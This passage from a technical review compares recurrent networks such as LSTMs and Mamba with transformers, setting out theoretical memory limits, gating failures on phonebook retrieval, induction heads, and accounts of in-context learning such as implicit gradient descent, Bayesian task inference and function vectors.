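The bracket task favors recurrence because a network reading from left to right needs to store at most two open brackets at a time. The result covers nonlinear networks such as LSTMs, so it is more relevant to the historical question than a result about SSMs. In experiments, small LSTMs were nearly perfect on strings of up to 400 symbols, while a one-layer transformer four times as wide struggled beyond 100. The advantage disappears once the transformer has a second layer. Sanford and colleagues also found a weakness of attention, which compares tokens in pairs. A single layer can easily detect whether two numbers in the input add up to zero (in modular arithmetic),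 but to detect three such numbers, its width or number of heads must grow with the input.

Bhattamishra and colleagues defend the seemingly unfair comparison between a network with fixed memory and one whose memory grows. They argue that researchers usually compare language models with equal numbers of parameters, so it is reasonable to ask what each architecture can do at a given size. That justifies the comparison for someone choosing an architecture, but whether it helps explain past failures depends on whether the older networks were anywhere near their limits.

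Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that a recurrent network cannot make up for a small state by reasoning in writing. If the state grows more slowly than the input, the network cannot do associative recall, look up the token at a given position or count a token's occurrences for long enough inputs, however much intermediate text it writes before answering. Everything it writes after reading the input comes from the state, so the text cannot contain anything that the state has lost. A transformer of constant size can do all of these tasks if the precision of its numbers grows logarithmically with the input length.

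They extend the result to a problem that doesn't look like retrieval, deciding whether a graph is a tree (connected and without loops). Each bit in a string becomes a node connected to one of two hubs, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. A final edge connects the nodes of two neighboring bits. This edge joins the two halves of the graph into a tree if the bits differ and creates a loop if they are equal. A network that reads this edge last must therefore remember enough from the earlier edges to tell whether the bits in each neighboring pair differ.

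Wen and colleagues also prove that adding one transformer layer at the end of a recurrent network removes the limitation. With that layer and written reasoning, the network can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. *KDA+* (2026) reviews other remedies, including widening the state, letting it grow slowly with the input, and storing part of it elsewhere.

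### Assembling evidence, maintaining a belief, addressing history

These theorems treat memory as a single quantity. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) separates three things a network must do with what it remembers, and finds that SSMs are better at some of them. In the paper's task, the prompt gives numerical inputs and outputs related by an unknown linear rule plus noise, and the network predicts each new output as the sequence goes on. The network must pair each output with the input that produced it (assembling evidence), combine the pairs into an estimate of the rule (maintaining a belief), and find the earlier input to which the estimate should be applied (addressing history).

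The performance measure is regret, which is the network's squared error minus that of an ideal Bayesian predictor, added up over all T steps. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average avoidable error per step stays constant, whereas if it grows as √T, that average shrinks toward zero.

The first tasks isolate belief maintenance by presenting each output together with its input. The comparison is between one layer of attention without the softmax and one layer of a state-space model (SSM) with fixed decay rates. Both can weight past evidence only by its age. Attention does best by giving equal weight to everything within a recent window, and the SSM does best with weights that fade exponentially. The SSM reaches the lowest regret possible for any weighting by age, while attention's regret is at least 15% higher (a factor of 2/√3).

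Practical models can avoid this restriction, but they show corresponding biases. In single-layer tests, Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret when equal weighting was ideal, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's when fading weights were ideal. Initializing each model with parameters that favored the opposite pattern largely closed both gaps. Each architecture could therefore represent either pattern, but they differed in which was easier to learn.

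Combining evidence is harder when each output arrives a fixed number of steps after its input. With a delay of K steps, an SSM can match each output to its input using a short convolution over K + 1 tokens, and keep the running estimate in its recurrent state. Attention has to use its stored context for both, and that context must grow at least as fast as √T. On a related prediction task with a delay of 16 steps, the smallest transformer that performed well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 that did.

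Attention has the advantage when the network must find an input by its content rather than its distance. Suppose each input carries one of R keys, and the network must find the latest input with a given key. Softmax attention can do this with a width that grows as log R, because its keys only have to be distinguishable from one another. The SSM has to keep the candidates distinct within its state, so the state must grow almost in proportion to R. Going from 32 keys to 1,024 doubles log R but multiplies R by 32. Attention's advantage in width is therefore exponential, although it also has to store the tokens themselves. In trained two-layer models, the transformer's required width stayed between 10 and 24 as R rose from 8 to 128, while Mamba-2's grew rapidly.

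Without the softmax, attention at any fixed depth has regret that grows in proportion to the number of steps, whatever its width. So storing every earlier token isn't enough, because the network must also choose sharply among them. Unlike the counting bound, the lower bound for SSMs doesn't depend on how precisely a computer stores the numbers. But it covers only SSMs in which just the first layer has input-dependent gates, and it doesn't cover LSTMs, whose gates also depend on the previous state.

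### Failing with room to spare

Recurrent networks fail long before their state is full, so capacity does not explain the observed failures. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained recurrent models, including LSTMs and Mamba, to look up a token by position in sequences over an alphabet of 64 symbols. Accuracy fell at lengths over 100, even for models with up to six layers and a width of 256, while a one-layer transformer of width 64 was nearly perfect. A sequence of 400 such symbols contains 2,400 bits, and a state of 256 numbers can hold 4,096 bits even at 16 bits per number. The researchers note that for a state of 128 numbers at 64 bits each, their theorem rules out success only beyond 8,000 tokens.

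The LSTM in *Repeat After Me* was even further from its memory limit. It had four layers of width 1,024, so a single layer's state at 16 bits per number could hold more than eleven times the 1,410 bits in a random string of 300 letters. Yet it never learned to copy such strings. It did learn to copy strings of up to 30 letters, but it needed 100 times as many training examples as a transformer, while Mamba needed 10 times as many. The LSTM had about 40 million parameters and the other models about 160 million, because larger LSTMs proved hard to train, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. But it does show that the LSTM had trouble learning to copy strings well before they were too long for its state to hold.

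Capacity still matters when training pushes a model to use all of it. Linear attention drops the softmax, which allows the network to run with a fixed-size state. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), networks trained specifically on recall could retrieve about one key-value pair for every 32 numbers in their state with a vocabulary of 8,192, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. Recall rose roughly in proportion to the size of the state, as the explanation predicts, and the number of parameters had a smaller effect. But usable capacity was only about a twentieth of the counting bound, since 32 numbers at 16 bits make 512 bits and a pair drawn from 8,192 tokens contains at most 26.

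One possible reason is redundancy. *SPARE* (2026) cites studies in which a few directions carried most of the energy in a recurrent state, although this varied considerably between layers. Enlarging the state doesn't necessarily help. *On Memory* (2025) tested networks that predict future images of an environment, and found that quadrupling the size of an SSM's state did not improve its recall of earlier scenes. The larger SSM still did worse than a modern variant of the LSTM. Image prediction differs from looking up a token, so this is only indirect evidence about language models.

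### A phonebook with the question first

Jelassi and colleagues also introduced a test closer to ordinary use. They gave pretrained models a list of random names and phone numbers, followed by two worked examples and a request for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Mamba models were slightly better than transformers of similar size at predicting text, so their weakness at looking up entries did not show in average prediction accuracy.

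If the problem is having to store the whole list, putting the question first should solve it. The network can hold the name, ignore entries that don't match and keep a single number. Some evidence supports this. *Just read twice* (2024) proves that the memory needed to decide whether two sets overlap depends on which set comes first. Repeating the context in the prompt, so that each piece of information comes both before and after every other, raised the scores of 16 recurrent language models by an average of 11 points over six tasks. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models to find a short run of letters in a string and return what followed it. The recurrent models did badly on strings longer than those in training when the run came after the string, but when it came first they still worked perfectly and did better than some of the transformers.

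However, Roger Waleffe and colleagues reported in 2024 that large pretrained Mamba models did far worse than transformers at looking up numbers in a phonebook, even when the question came first. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) investigated why in *Beyond State Capacity*. They used two Mamba-2 models, one with 8 billion parameters trained on general text and one with 7.3 billion tuned for code. Each prompt gave the name to look up, listed names with ten-digit numbers, and then asked for the number again. Accuracy fell as the list grew.

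The state could hold far more than the answer. Each layer of these models has a state of 1,048,576 numbers, or about 16.8 million bits at 16 bits each. One phone number contains about 33 bits, and all the phone numbers in a list of 150 entries contain about 5,000 bits. The counting bound therefore would not explain a failure at this length, even with the question last. The practical capacity measured for linear attention is lower, at 36 numbers of state per pair. If that figure carried over to Mamba-2, a single layer would still have room for about 29,000 pairs, so this limit would not explain a failure either.

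Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" in front of the right entry. This flag adds at most two tokens and reveals none of the digits, but it more than doubled the general-text model's accuracy on long lists. Accuracy still fell as lists grew, but much less steeply. To find out whether the models had failed without the flag because they didn't store the answer or because they couldn't read it out, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained simple classifiers to identify the right profession from the state. The classifiers succeeded more often and at earlier layers when the entry was flagged, which means that much of the problem was in storing the answer.

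In Mamba, storage depends on a gate, a positive number Δ that the model computes for each token. In simplified form, the update is

h_t = e^{ΔA} h_{t−1} + Δ B x_t

where A is negative. With A = −1, a gate of 0.01 preserves 99% of the old state and writes almost nothing, while a gate of 3 preserves only 5% and writes strongly. To keep the right phone number, the gates must open at its digits and stay nearly closed for the entries that follow. Without the flag, the gates distinguished less clearly between the right digits and the others.

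Yarden and colleagues tested whether this caused the failure. They recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the right number in a flagged prompt and inserted them at the same digits in the unflagged version. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy on the flagged prompt to the unflagged level. By multiplying the original gate values at those digits by a constant, they could make accuracy nearly perfect or nearly zero. These interventions on the recurrent network itself show that the state could hold the answer and the rest of the network could retrieve it if the gates opened at the right moment. But the experimenters had to supply the location of the answer, which is the information the model had failed to use.

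They traced this failure to the order in which layers process information. A layer's gate depends only on that layer's representation of the token, so it can open at the right digits only if earlier layers have already combined the digits' representation with the name in the question, which may be hundreds of tokens back. With the flag, a classifier could tell relevant digits from irrelevant ones within one or two layers, but without it, the classifier's accuracy leveled off only after nearly 10 layers. The gates lagged behind the representation. Relevance became detectable in both at about the same layer, but a classifier's accuracy on the gates then rose gradually, over roughly 10 layers.

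The gates often responded to a relevant token too late. When Yarden and colleagues replaced the gates in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on, most of the improvement came from early and middle layers. In some of these layers, the token's representation already showed that it was relevant, but the gate did not yet reflect this. Replacing the whole representation, not just the gates, gave nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the gates were the main problem in these layers.

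The cause could be the design, since each gate depends on one token's representation, or the training, since ordinary text may rarely require a model to carry a question across hundreds of tokens. Yarden and colleagues leave this open. *Repeat After Me* suggests that training is at least part of the cause, because its small models used a question given in advance after being trained to do so. But their strings were much shorter than the phonebooks, so the design may still become a problem at greater lengths.

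It's also uncertain whether the finding applies to LSTMs. An LSTM's gates depend on its previous state as well as the current token, so a layer that has stored the name could use it directly when setting its gates. In principle this would avoid the delay found in Mamba. An LSTM could still fail on the phonebook task for other reasons, and Yarden and colleagues did not test one.

### Inputs as short as SCAN's

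The counting bound is irrelevant to the best-known failures of recombination. SCAN has 20,910 commands, so 15 bits are enough to give each one a different state. Another 6 bits can record the network's position in an answer of up to 48 actions, so two 16-bit numbers could hold both.

The networks' results confirm that they could store the commands. An LSTM was nearly perfect on the random split, which has the same kind of commands as the "jump" test, and attention over the whole command helped little on "jump". The fixed-size state might still have made a general solution harder to learn, as it may have done for copying. But an LSTM trained on only 4% of the commands did well on the rest, so learning to store a SCAN command cannot have required much data.

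Limited memory is a more plausible explanation for failures to recall information from the prompt, but even there the old tests required little memory. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, 31 pairs drawn from 40 symbols contain at most 330 bits, which would fit into 21 numbers of 16 bits each. The LSTMs' states had room for every pair, so explaining why they usually failed requires explaining why they so rarely learned to match a key with its earlier occurrence.

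## Continuing a repeated pattern: induction heads

Transformers use a two-step induction circuit to match a key with its earlier occurrence. Researchers know what each step does, and they have shown that in-context learning in small transformers depends on this circuit. Some recurrent models retrieve information in a similar way but less precisely, and two of them performed about as well as a transformer once researchers built the matching step into them. None of these experiments added that step to an LSTM.

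### How the circuit finds the 3

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. At each position, a head adds its output to the token's vector, so later layers can use it. The induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. In the prompt A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the right answer is 3, because 3 followed C earlier.

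The head in the earlier layer attends from every token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at the 3 then records that the token is a 3 and that a C came before it.

The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the final C, its query comes from the current token, but its keys come from what the earlier head added. The query therefore matches the key at the 3, the only position with a C before it. The induction head then copies that position's own token, which makes 3 the most probable output.

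| Token | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding token, added by the earlier head | – | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |
| Score for the query "C" (illustrative) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these scores, the softmax gives the 3 a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 8), or about 0.98. In a prompt with 32 pairs, there would be 64 other tokens, and the same score of 6 would give a weight of 0.86. A score of about 8 would bring the weight back to 0.98, so a modest increase in the score makes up for a much longer list.

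A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this. Its key at the 3 depends only on the 3 and its position, so it holds no information about the C before it. The final C could attend to the earlier C, but copying from that position would produce another C.

The circuit works the same way whatever the tokens are, so it can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens even if that sequence never occurred in training. In terms of the 1988 debate, the network contains a mechanism with parts rather than a list of memorized pairs.

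### The evidence from transformers

A group at Anthropic first described the circuit in 2021, in two-layer transformers that contained only attention. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a network predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure covers more than learning a task from examples, because repeated names and phrases also make later tokens easier to predict.

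In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose suddenly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At 0.4 nats, the models typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never developed them and gained little in-context learning.

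The changes in individual predictions also fit what the circuit would do. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the networks got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

A change to the architecture gave stronger evidence. If an induction head only needs keys that carry information about the preceding token, then a network that has such keys from the start shouldn't need a second layer. Olsson and colleagues therefore let each head mix every key with the one before it:

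k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one-layer transformers developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier in training. The change is a nearly ideal transplant test because it adds only one trainable number per head. It explains why one-layer transformers failed, but recurrent networks may have failed for other reasons.

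The researchers also removed heads from trained networks. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning, as measured here, came from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models, so the argument there rests mainly on timing, with only 15 snapshots of training. They acknowledge that the sudden change could be the point at which a network first learns to combine layers. This would allow induction heads to form, but also other mechanisms that might produce much of the in-context learning.

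Later research extended these removals to larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of disabling every induction head in language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to predict artificial sequences from patterns in the prompt. Without induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it evidently had another way to do part of the task. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

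Attention does not guarantee that induction heads will form quickly, or at all. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads form more slowly when contexts are longer. The 2022 experiments with handwritten characters showed that transformers need suitably repetitive training data to learn in context.

### Linking keys to values in recurrent models

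Arora and colleagues looked for the same circuit in other architectures. Each prompt contained 32 key-value pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. They trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256, on about 100,000 prompts, and tuned the learning rate for each architecture. Attention got its perfect score at every width from 32 up, and Mamba got its 91% at width 256. Based, a recurrent model that combines linear attention with a short convolution, reached 99.06%, while H3 and Hyena failed.

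The researchers corrupted a key and then restored activations between the first two layers. They found the link at the value in nearly all the attention networks, as expected from an induction circuit, and also in Based. Most of the other recurrent and convolutional models had no such link. In the best Mamba, H3 and Hyena networks, the first layer had already brought the answer to the final query. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.

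The result for Based matters most here because it shows that a network without full softmax attention can learn induction. The difference between induction and direct retrieval may be smaller than it seems. The test examined activations between layers, and for technical reasons the researchers did not look inside Mamba's recurrent component. Mamba's convolution lets the C and the 3 enter the state together, so a single layer could store the link between them, and the convolution would then perform the function of the earlier attention head. A one-layer transformer with mixed keys would also complete the task within one layer, so this test would count it as direct retrieval.

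A simplified calculation shows how a recurrent state can store such links and why it may retrieve them less cleanly. Let A have the key (1, 0) and C the key (0, 1). At each value, the network multiplies the value by its key and adds the result to the state. After A 2 C 3, the state is

2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3)

To look up C, the network multiplies the state by C's key, number by number, and adds the results: 0 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 3. But suppose F has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the other two. After the network reads F 9, the state is (7.4, 10.2), and the same lookup returns 10.2 instead of 3.

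Softmax attention can handle the same keys. Without the division by √d, the query (0, 20) gives A, C and F scores of 0, 20 and 16, and the output is about 3.1. A larger query makes the softmax more selective, but in the linear state it only makes the output larger. Real SSMs have gates and many more dimensions, which reduce this interference but may not remove it.

Despite its imperfect recall, Mamba did well on a retrieval task closer to language. In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, but in language the distance between related words varies. Answering who ate the chicken in "John had chicken and Mary had pork" requires linking words that aren't adjacent. Arora and colleagues imitated this with strings from a random grammar, in which the distance between a symbol and its parent varies, and tested whether models could retrieve a given symbol's parent.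 With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. With 8,192 symbols, attention was slightly ahead, but only in the narrower networks. Attention and Based again used mainly induction, while Mamba used direct retrieval.

The researchers then left 20% of the possible question-answer pairs out of training, so the task also tested recombination. The widest attention network scored 96% on familiar pairs and 68% on new ones. Attention did best overall, but H3 generalized to new pairs nearly as well, despite low scores on familiar ones. Arora and colleagues conclude that induction is no more general than direct retrieval. So if a recurrent network lacks the transformer's circuit, that alone doesn't explain a failure to recombine.

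### The same two steps in pretrained models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, disagree that the mechanisms differ, finding that large pretrained transformers and SSMs both use what they call gather-and-aggregate heads. Their main example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects, answered with a letter from A to D. A gather head condenses each option, such as "B. Access Point", into the line break at its end. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and picks out the right option. As in the induction circuit, one head stores information at a later token and another fetches it. But the aggregate head selects the option that fits the question, whereas an induction head looks for the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

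To isolate these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter transformer, for as long as its MMLU score held up. They then kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers. The pruned model scored 66% on MMLU, but removing either head lowered that score to about 25%, the level of guessing. Its score on general knowledge tests stayed at 39%.

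The collapse was so complete partly because the pruning had removed other heads that could do the same job. In the full model, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 86% to 76% on a list of 20 key-value pairs, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. Disabling 10 retrieval heads lowered the full model's MMLU score from 68% to 62%, and disabling 20 lowered it to 38%.

The researchers found similar heads in two SSMs, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. They confirmed the heads' role by restricting gather heads to the text of each option and aggregate heads to the line breaks, which did not reduce MMLU accuracy. But the heads were less precise than Llama's and also picked up neighboring tokens. The pruned Llama needed only one aggregate head to reach 98% of its MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% of its own and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

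Llamba is weak evidence that the two architectures arrive at the same mechanism independently, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama. Its gather and aggregate heads appear in the same layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence because it was not trained to imitate Llama and still developed these heads, in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to model size. Arora and colleagues trained networks of at most three layers on artificial tasks, while Bick and colleagues studied large pretrained models on standard benchmarks. The tasks may also matter. One layer with a convolution may be enough when each answer is a single token next to its key, but an option several words long has to be condensed before the model can select it. Both findings could therefore be correct. In either case, SSMs can retrieve information from the prompt, so an explanation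 of their failures has to account for why they often do it less accurately.

### Replacing a head, and mixing the two kinds of layer

Bick and colleagues also built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer. It scored 64% on general knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Replacing one SSM head in layer 17 with Llama's attention head raised the MMLU score to 44%, and replacing a second raised it to 50%. Replacing any other whole layer had little effect or lowered the score.

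This is strong evidence that poor aggregation caused part of this model's failure. But the attention head was already trained, and the layers around it had learned to imitate those of the model it came from, so the same head would probably not work in an independently trained SSM. The released Llamba-8B has no attention and scores 61%, so more training can also close much of the gap. The 33% score reflects the layer-by-layer training as much as the architecture.

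Hybrid models, which contain both attention and SSM layers, tend to learn to use attention for retrieval. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. When Bick and colleagues disabled aggregation in nine of its attention heads, its MMLU score fell from 64% to 35%, while its knowledge score stayed at about 70%. The model had learned to aggregate mostly with attention, which suggests that attention makes aggregation easier to learn, though it doesn't show that SSM layers cannot do it.

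### Matching more than one token

An ordinary induction head matches a single token, which is often too little to predict what comes next. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which longer matches help prediction. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated machine with up to 12 states. In each state, the machine produces one of up to four symbols, and that symbol determines the next state. The network has to infer from the strings which symbols can come next, and the test uses machines that did not appear in training.

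Transformers did much better than the nine other architectures, including an LSTM. Without a great deal of training data, most of the others did worse than a simple program that counts which symbols have followed the last few. By contrast, every architecture except S4 learned associative recall from 5,000 examples, though the LSTM did comparatively poorly with fewer.

The transformers developed what Akyürek and colleagues call n-gram heads. In one eight-layer transformer, heads in two early layers each attended to the preceding token. Together, they made the last two tokens available to later layers. A head in layer 5 then attended to whatever had followed the same two tokens earlier. After "n h", for example, it attended to every symbol that had previously come after "n h".

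A large transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a program that counts three-symbol sequences (a distance of 0.21, where 0 means identical predictions) than to the machine's true probabilities (0.36). This suggests that the transformer mostly counted local patterns and did not work out the machine's states. However, the evidence is observational, since the researchers did not remove the heads to see whether performance fell.

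The researchers built such heads into two other models, RetNet and GLA, which are recurrent and based on linear attention. Each added head attends equally to every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the last one, two or three tokens. The matching is built in, so the network only has to learn how to use the head's output. The table shows how often each model, after training on 2,500 examples, predicted a symbol the machine could produce.

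| Added heads match | RetNet (%) | GLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added heads | 80.0 | 52.6 |
| One token | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| One and two tokens | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| One, two and three tokens | 94.0 | 94.6 |

The transformer scored 92.6% without added heads. Both recurrent models therefore scored higher, though the transformer's probabilities were still slightly closer to the true ones. RetNet made most of its improvement only when the heads could match two tokens, so an ordinary induction head would not have been enough.

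This is the clearest success in adding induction heads to recurrent models. But the heads supply both a matching rule and a record, outside the model's fixed-size state, of which tokens have followed each context. The experiment therefore can't show whether the recurrent models lacked the rule, the record or both. The record stays small here because an alphabet of 18 symbols allows only 324 two-symbol contexts, but it would keep growing in ordinary text.

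On ordinary text, however, the added heads helped the transformer most. Akyürek and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Adding the heads lowered perplexity by 6.7% for the transformer (from 16.96 to 15.82), 4.2% for RetNet (from 16.55 to 15.86) and 2.6% for GLA (from 15.65 to 15.24). The paper's abstract describes adding the heads to "recurrent and convolutional models", but the paper reports results only for RetNet, GLA and the transformer. The LSTM, Mamba and the convolutional models did not receive them.

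Before the heads were added, the transformer had the worst perplexity of the three models. At this size and with this much data, it had evidently not learned to match patterns as well as it could have. The added heads therefore supplied something all three models lacked, and their benefit on ordinary text does little to explain why recurrent models in particular fell behind.

### What this explains about LSTMs

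By the four tests, induction heads are a good explanation of how transformers do recall and a partial explanation of why some SSMs do it worse. The causal evidence in small transformers is strong. Some SSMs have a weaker form of the mechanism, and adding attention or n-gram heads improves their performance. But the evidence for LSTMs is almost entirely score comparisons, and none of the interventions or transplants described here involved an LSTM.

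An LSTM could in principle do recall without a convolution, because its state can still contain the C when the 3 arrives. The input gate could store the 3 in a part of the memory cell reserved for C, and the output gate could expose that part when C comes back. Each key would need its own part of the cell, so this would be practical with 40 symbols but not with 8,192. This mechanism would fit the results of Lee and colleagues, whose best LSTM came close to the transformers with 40 symbols while most runs failed. But none of these studies examined whether the successful LSTMs worked this way.

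The matched comparisons are also incomplete. Akyürek and colleagues gave each architecture the same training examples and matched their language models in parameters and training tokens, but not necessarily in compute. Their LSTM learned associative recall once it had enough examples, so it may have needed more data rather than lacked the ability. A more direct test would compare an LSTM with added one-token matching heads to an unmodified LSTM trained on more data, and examine how each finds the answer.

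Even if the test succeeded, induction heads would explain only failures in which the prompt contains something to copy. A SCAN command contains no earlier example of "jump twice", so an induction head has nothing to copy. Literal copying also cannot explain how a model infers a rule from a few worked examples and gives an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt.

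## Inferring a task from examples in the prompt

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a good language model answers "small", which is not in the prompt. An induction head would not help, because at the last colon it would copy what followed earlier colons, favoring "cold" or "short". The model has to infer from two examples that the task is to give opposites, and then apply that to a new word.

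Researchers have proposed that a transformer infers the task by fitting a rule to the examples, by recognizing a task from its training, or by forming an internal activation that represents the task. These accounts are partly compatible. Recurrent networks can also do much of what each one describes, which makes it difficult to use them to explain why earlier architectures failed.

### Fitting a rule by gradient descent

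Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly measures the error and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. According to the implicit-optimization account, a trained transformer does something similar while it reads a prompt, but it changes its activations instead of its weights. The clearest case is linear regression. The prompt contains inputs x_i, each a list of numbers, and outputs y_i = w · x_i, where w is an unknown list of coefficients. The network must predict the output for a new input x_q.

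To solve this by gradient descent, start with w = 0 and take the squared error on the examples:

L(w) = ½ Σ (y_i − w · x_i)²

At w = 0 the gradient is −Σ y_i x_i, so one step of size η gives

w = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for the new input is

w · x_q = η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

Attention without the softmax computes exactly this sum if the keys are the inputs x_i, the values are the outputs y_i scaled by η, and the query is x_q. One layer can therefore take one gradient step if each token holds both an input and its output.

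Suppose the prompt pairs (1, 0) with 2 and (0, 1) with 3, and ends with the query (1, 1). With η = 1, the step gives w = (2, 3) and the prediction is 5, which is correct and appears nowhere in the prompt. One step isn't always enough. If the prompt also pairs (1, 1) with 5, a step with η = 1/3 gives w = (2.33, 2.67), which predicts 2.33 for (1, 0) instead of 2. More steps would reduce the error, and a deeper network could perform one step in each layer.

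*In-Context Occam's Razor* credits constructions of this kind to several groups, including Johannes von Oswald and colleagues in 2022, and notes that few studies have examined whether training produces such weights. Trained transformers come close to the least-squares solution, the rule that fits the examples with the smallest squared error, but many algorithms reach that solution, so this behavior doesn't show whether the transformers learned the constructed weights.

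A recurrent network can take the same step by adding y_t x_t to its state after each example. The state needs only as many numbers as one input has, however long the prompt is. Even an exact least-squares solution for the 20-dimensional rule that Lee and colleagues used needs only 230 running totals. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) cites earlier work showing that SSMs can implement gradient descent. An LSTM would have to approximate the products y_t x_t with its gates, which may be why the best LSTMs in Lee and colleagues' experiments found only a rough version of the rule. That explanation would depend on how LSTMs multiply, which the gradient-descent account doesn't cover.

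### Recognizing a task from training

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a Bayesian explanation along with their experiments on synthetic text. On this view, training gives the network a stock of tasks, and the prompt changes how probable each one is:

p(next | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) × p(next | prompt, task)

Suppose two relevant tasks appeared equally often in training: giving the opposite of a word and giving any related word. Each answer in the prompt has a probability of 80% under the first task and 10% under the second. After "hot: cold", the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of opposites, and after "tall: short" they are 64 to 1. The network should then predict almost entirely as if the task were to give opposites.

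*In-Context Occam's Razor* tests a less obvious consequence with its two kinds of random process, which look back either one symbol or three. The more complex kind can imitate the simpler one perfectly, so a sequence from a simple process fits both. A Bayesian predictor still prefers the simple kind, because the complex kind spreads its probability over many more possible sequences. For a sequence of length T over V symbols, and a process that looks back s symbols, the approximation is

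log p(sequence | s) ≈ fit − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T

With three symbols and a sequence length of 300, the penalty is about 17 for s = 1 and 154 for s = 3. When both fit equally well, the penalty strongly favors the simpler process.

Transformers trained on both simple and complex sequences behaved this way, using one symbol of context for the simple sequences and three for the complex ones. Transformers trained only on complex sequences did not switch to the simpler statistics when given a simple sequence. This also fits the Bayesian account, since a kind of task absent from training would have a prior probability of zero.

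LSTMs needed more capacity to do the same, but transformers also needed a minimum capacity. One with six layers and a width of 30 learned the simple processes but failed on the complex ones, while wider versions learned both. The Bayesian formula describes what a good predictor should output, whatever network computes it, so we can't use it to explain why an LSTM needs more capacity to produce that output.

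Zhang and Xing argue that recurrence is well suited to Bayesian prediction. In their tasks, the network receives noisy measurements of a hidden quantity that changes over time. If the rules of the system are known, the best predictor is a Kalman filter, which revises its estimate after each measurement with a linear update much like an SSM's. They prove that a trained SSM approaches the best possible prediction as the prompt and the number of training tasks grow, assuming that the gates are expressive enough and that training finds the best weights. They also claim that SSMs have an advantage over transformers when the noise at successive steps is correlated. But the model they use to represent a transformer treats the measurements as independent, so the proof doesn't cover transformers that use the order of the sequence.

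### An activation that carries the task

If a network has inferred that the task is to give opposites, some activation inside it should carry that information. Roee Hendel's group and Eric Todd's group found such activations at about the same time, and Todd's group called them function vectors. Averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts that show opposites produces a function vector for that task. Adding it to the network's activations on another prompt makes the network give opposites there, even if that prompt's own examples are useless.

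Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for these heads in 12 transformers with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts for the same task:

score = p(right answer, with replacement) − p(right answer, without)

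They treated the 2% of heads with the highest scores as function-vector heads. On the shuffled prompts, adding these heads' combined output a third of the way through the network restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except one with 2.8 billion parameters. This is strong causal evidence that the vectors carry the task, but it doesn't show how later layers use them to turn "big" into "small".

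To compare function-vector heads with induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind by fixing its output at an average value. Accuracy fell more without the function-vector heads, especially in larger models, but it also fell without the induction heads, partly because the two kinds overlap. Function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than at least 90% of all heads. When the researchers disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as little accuracy as when random heads were disabled. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

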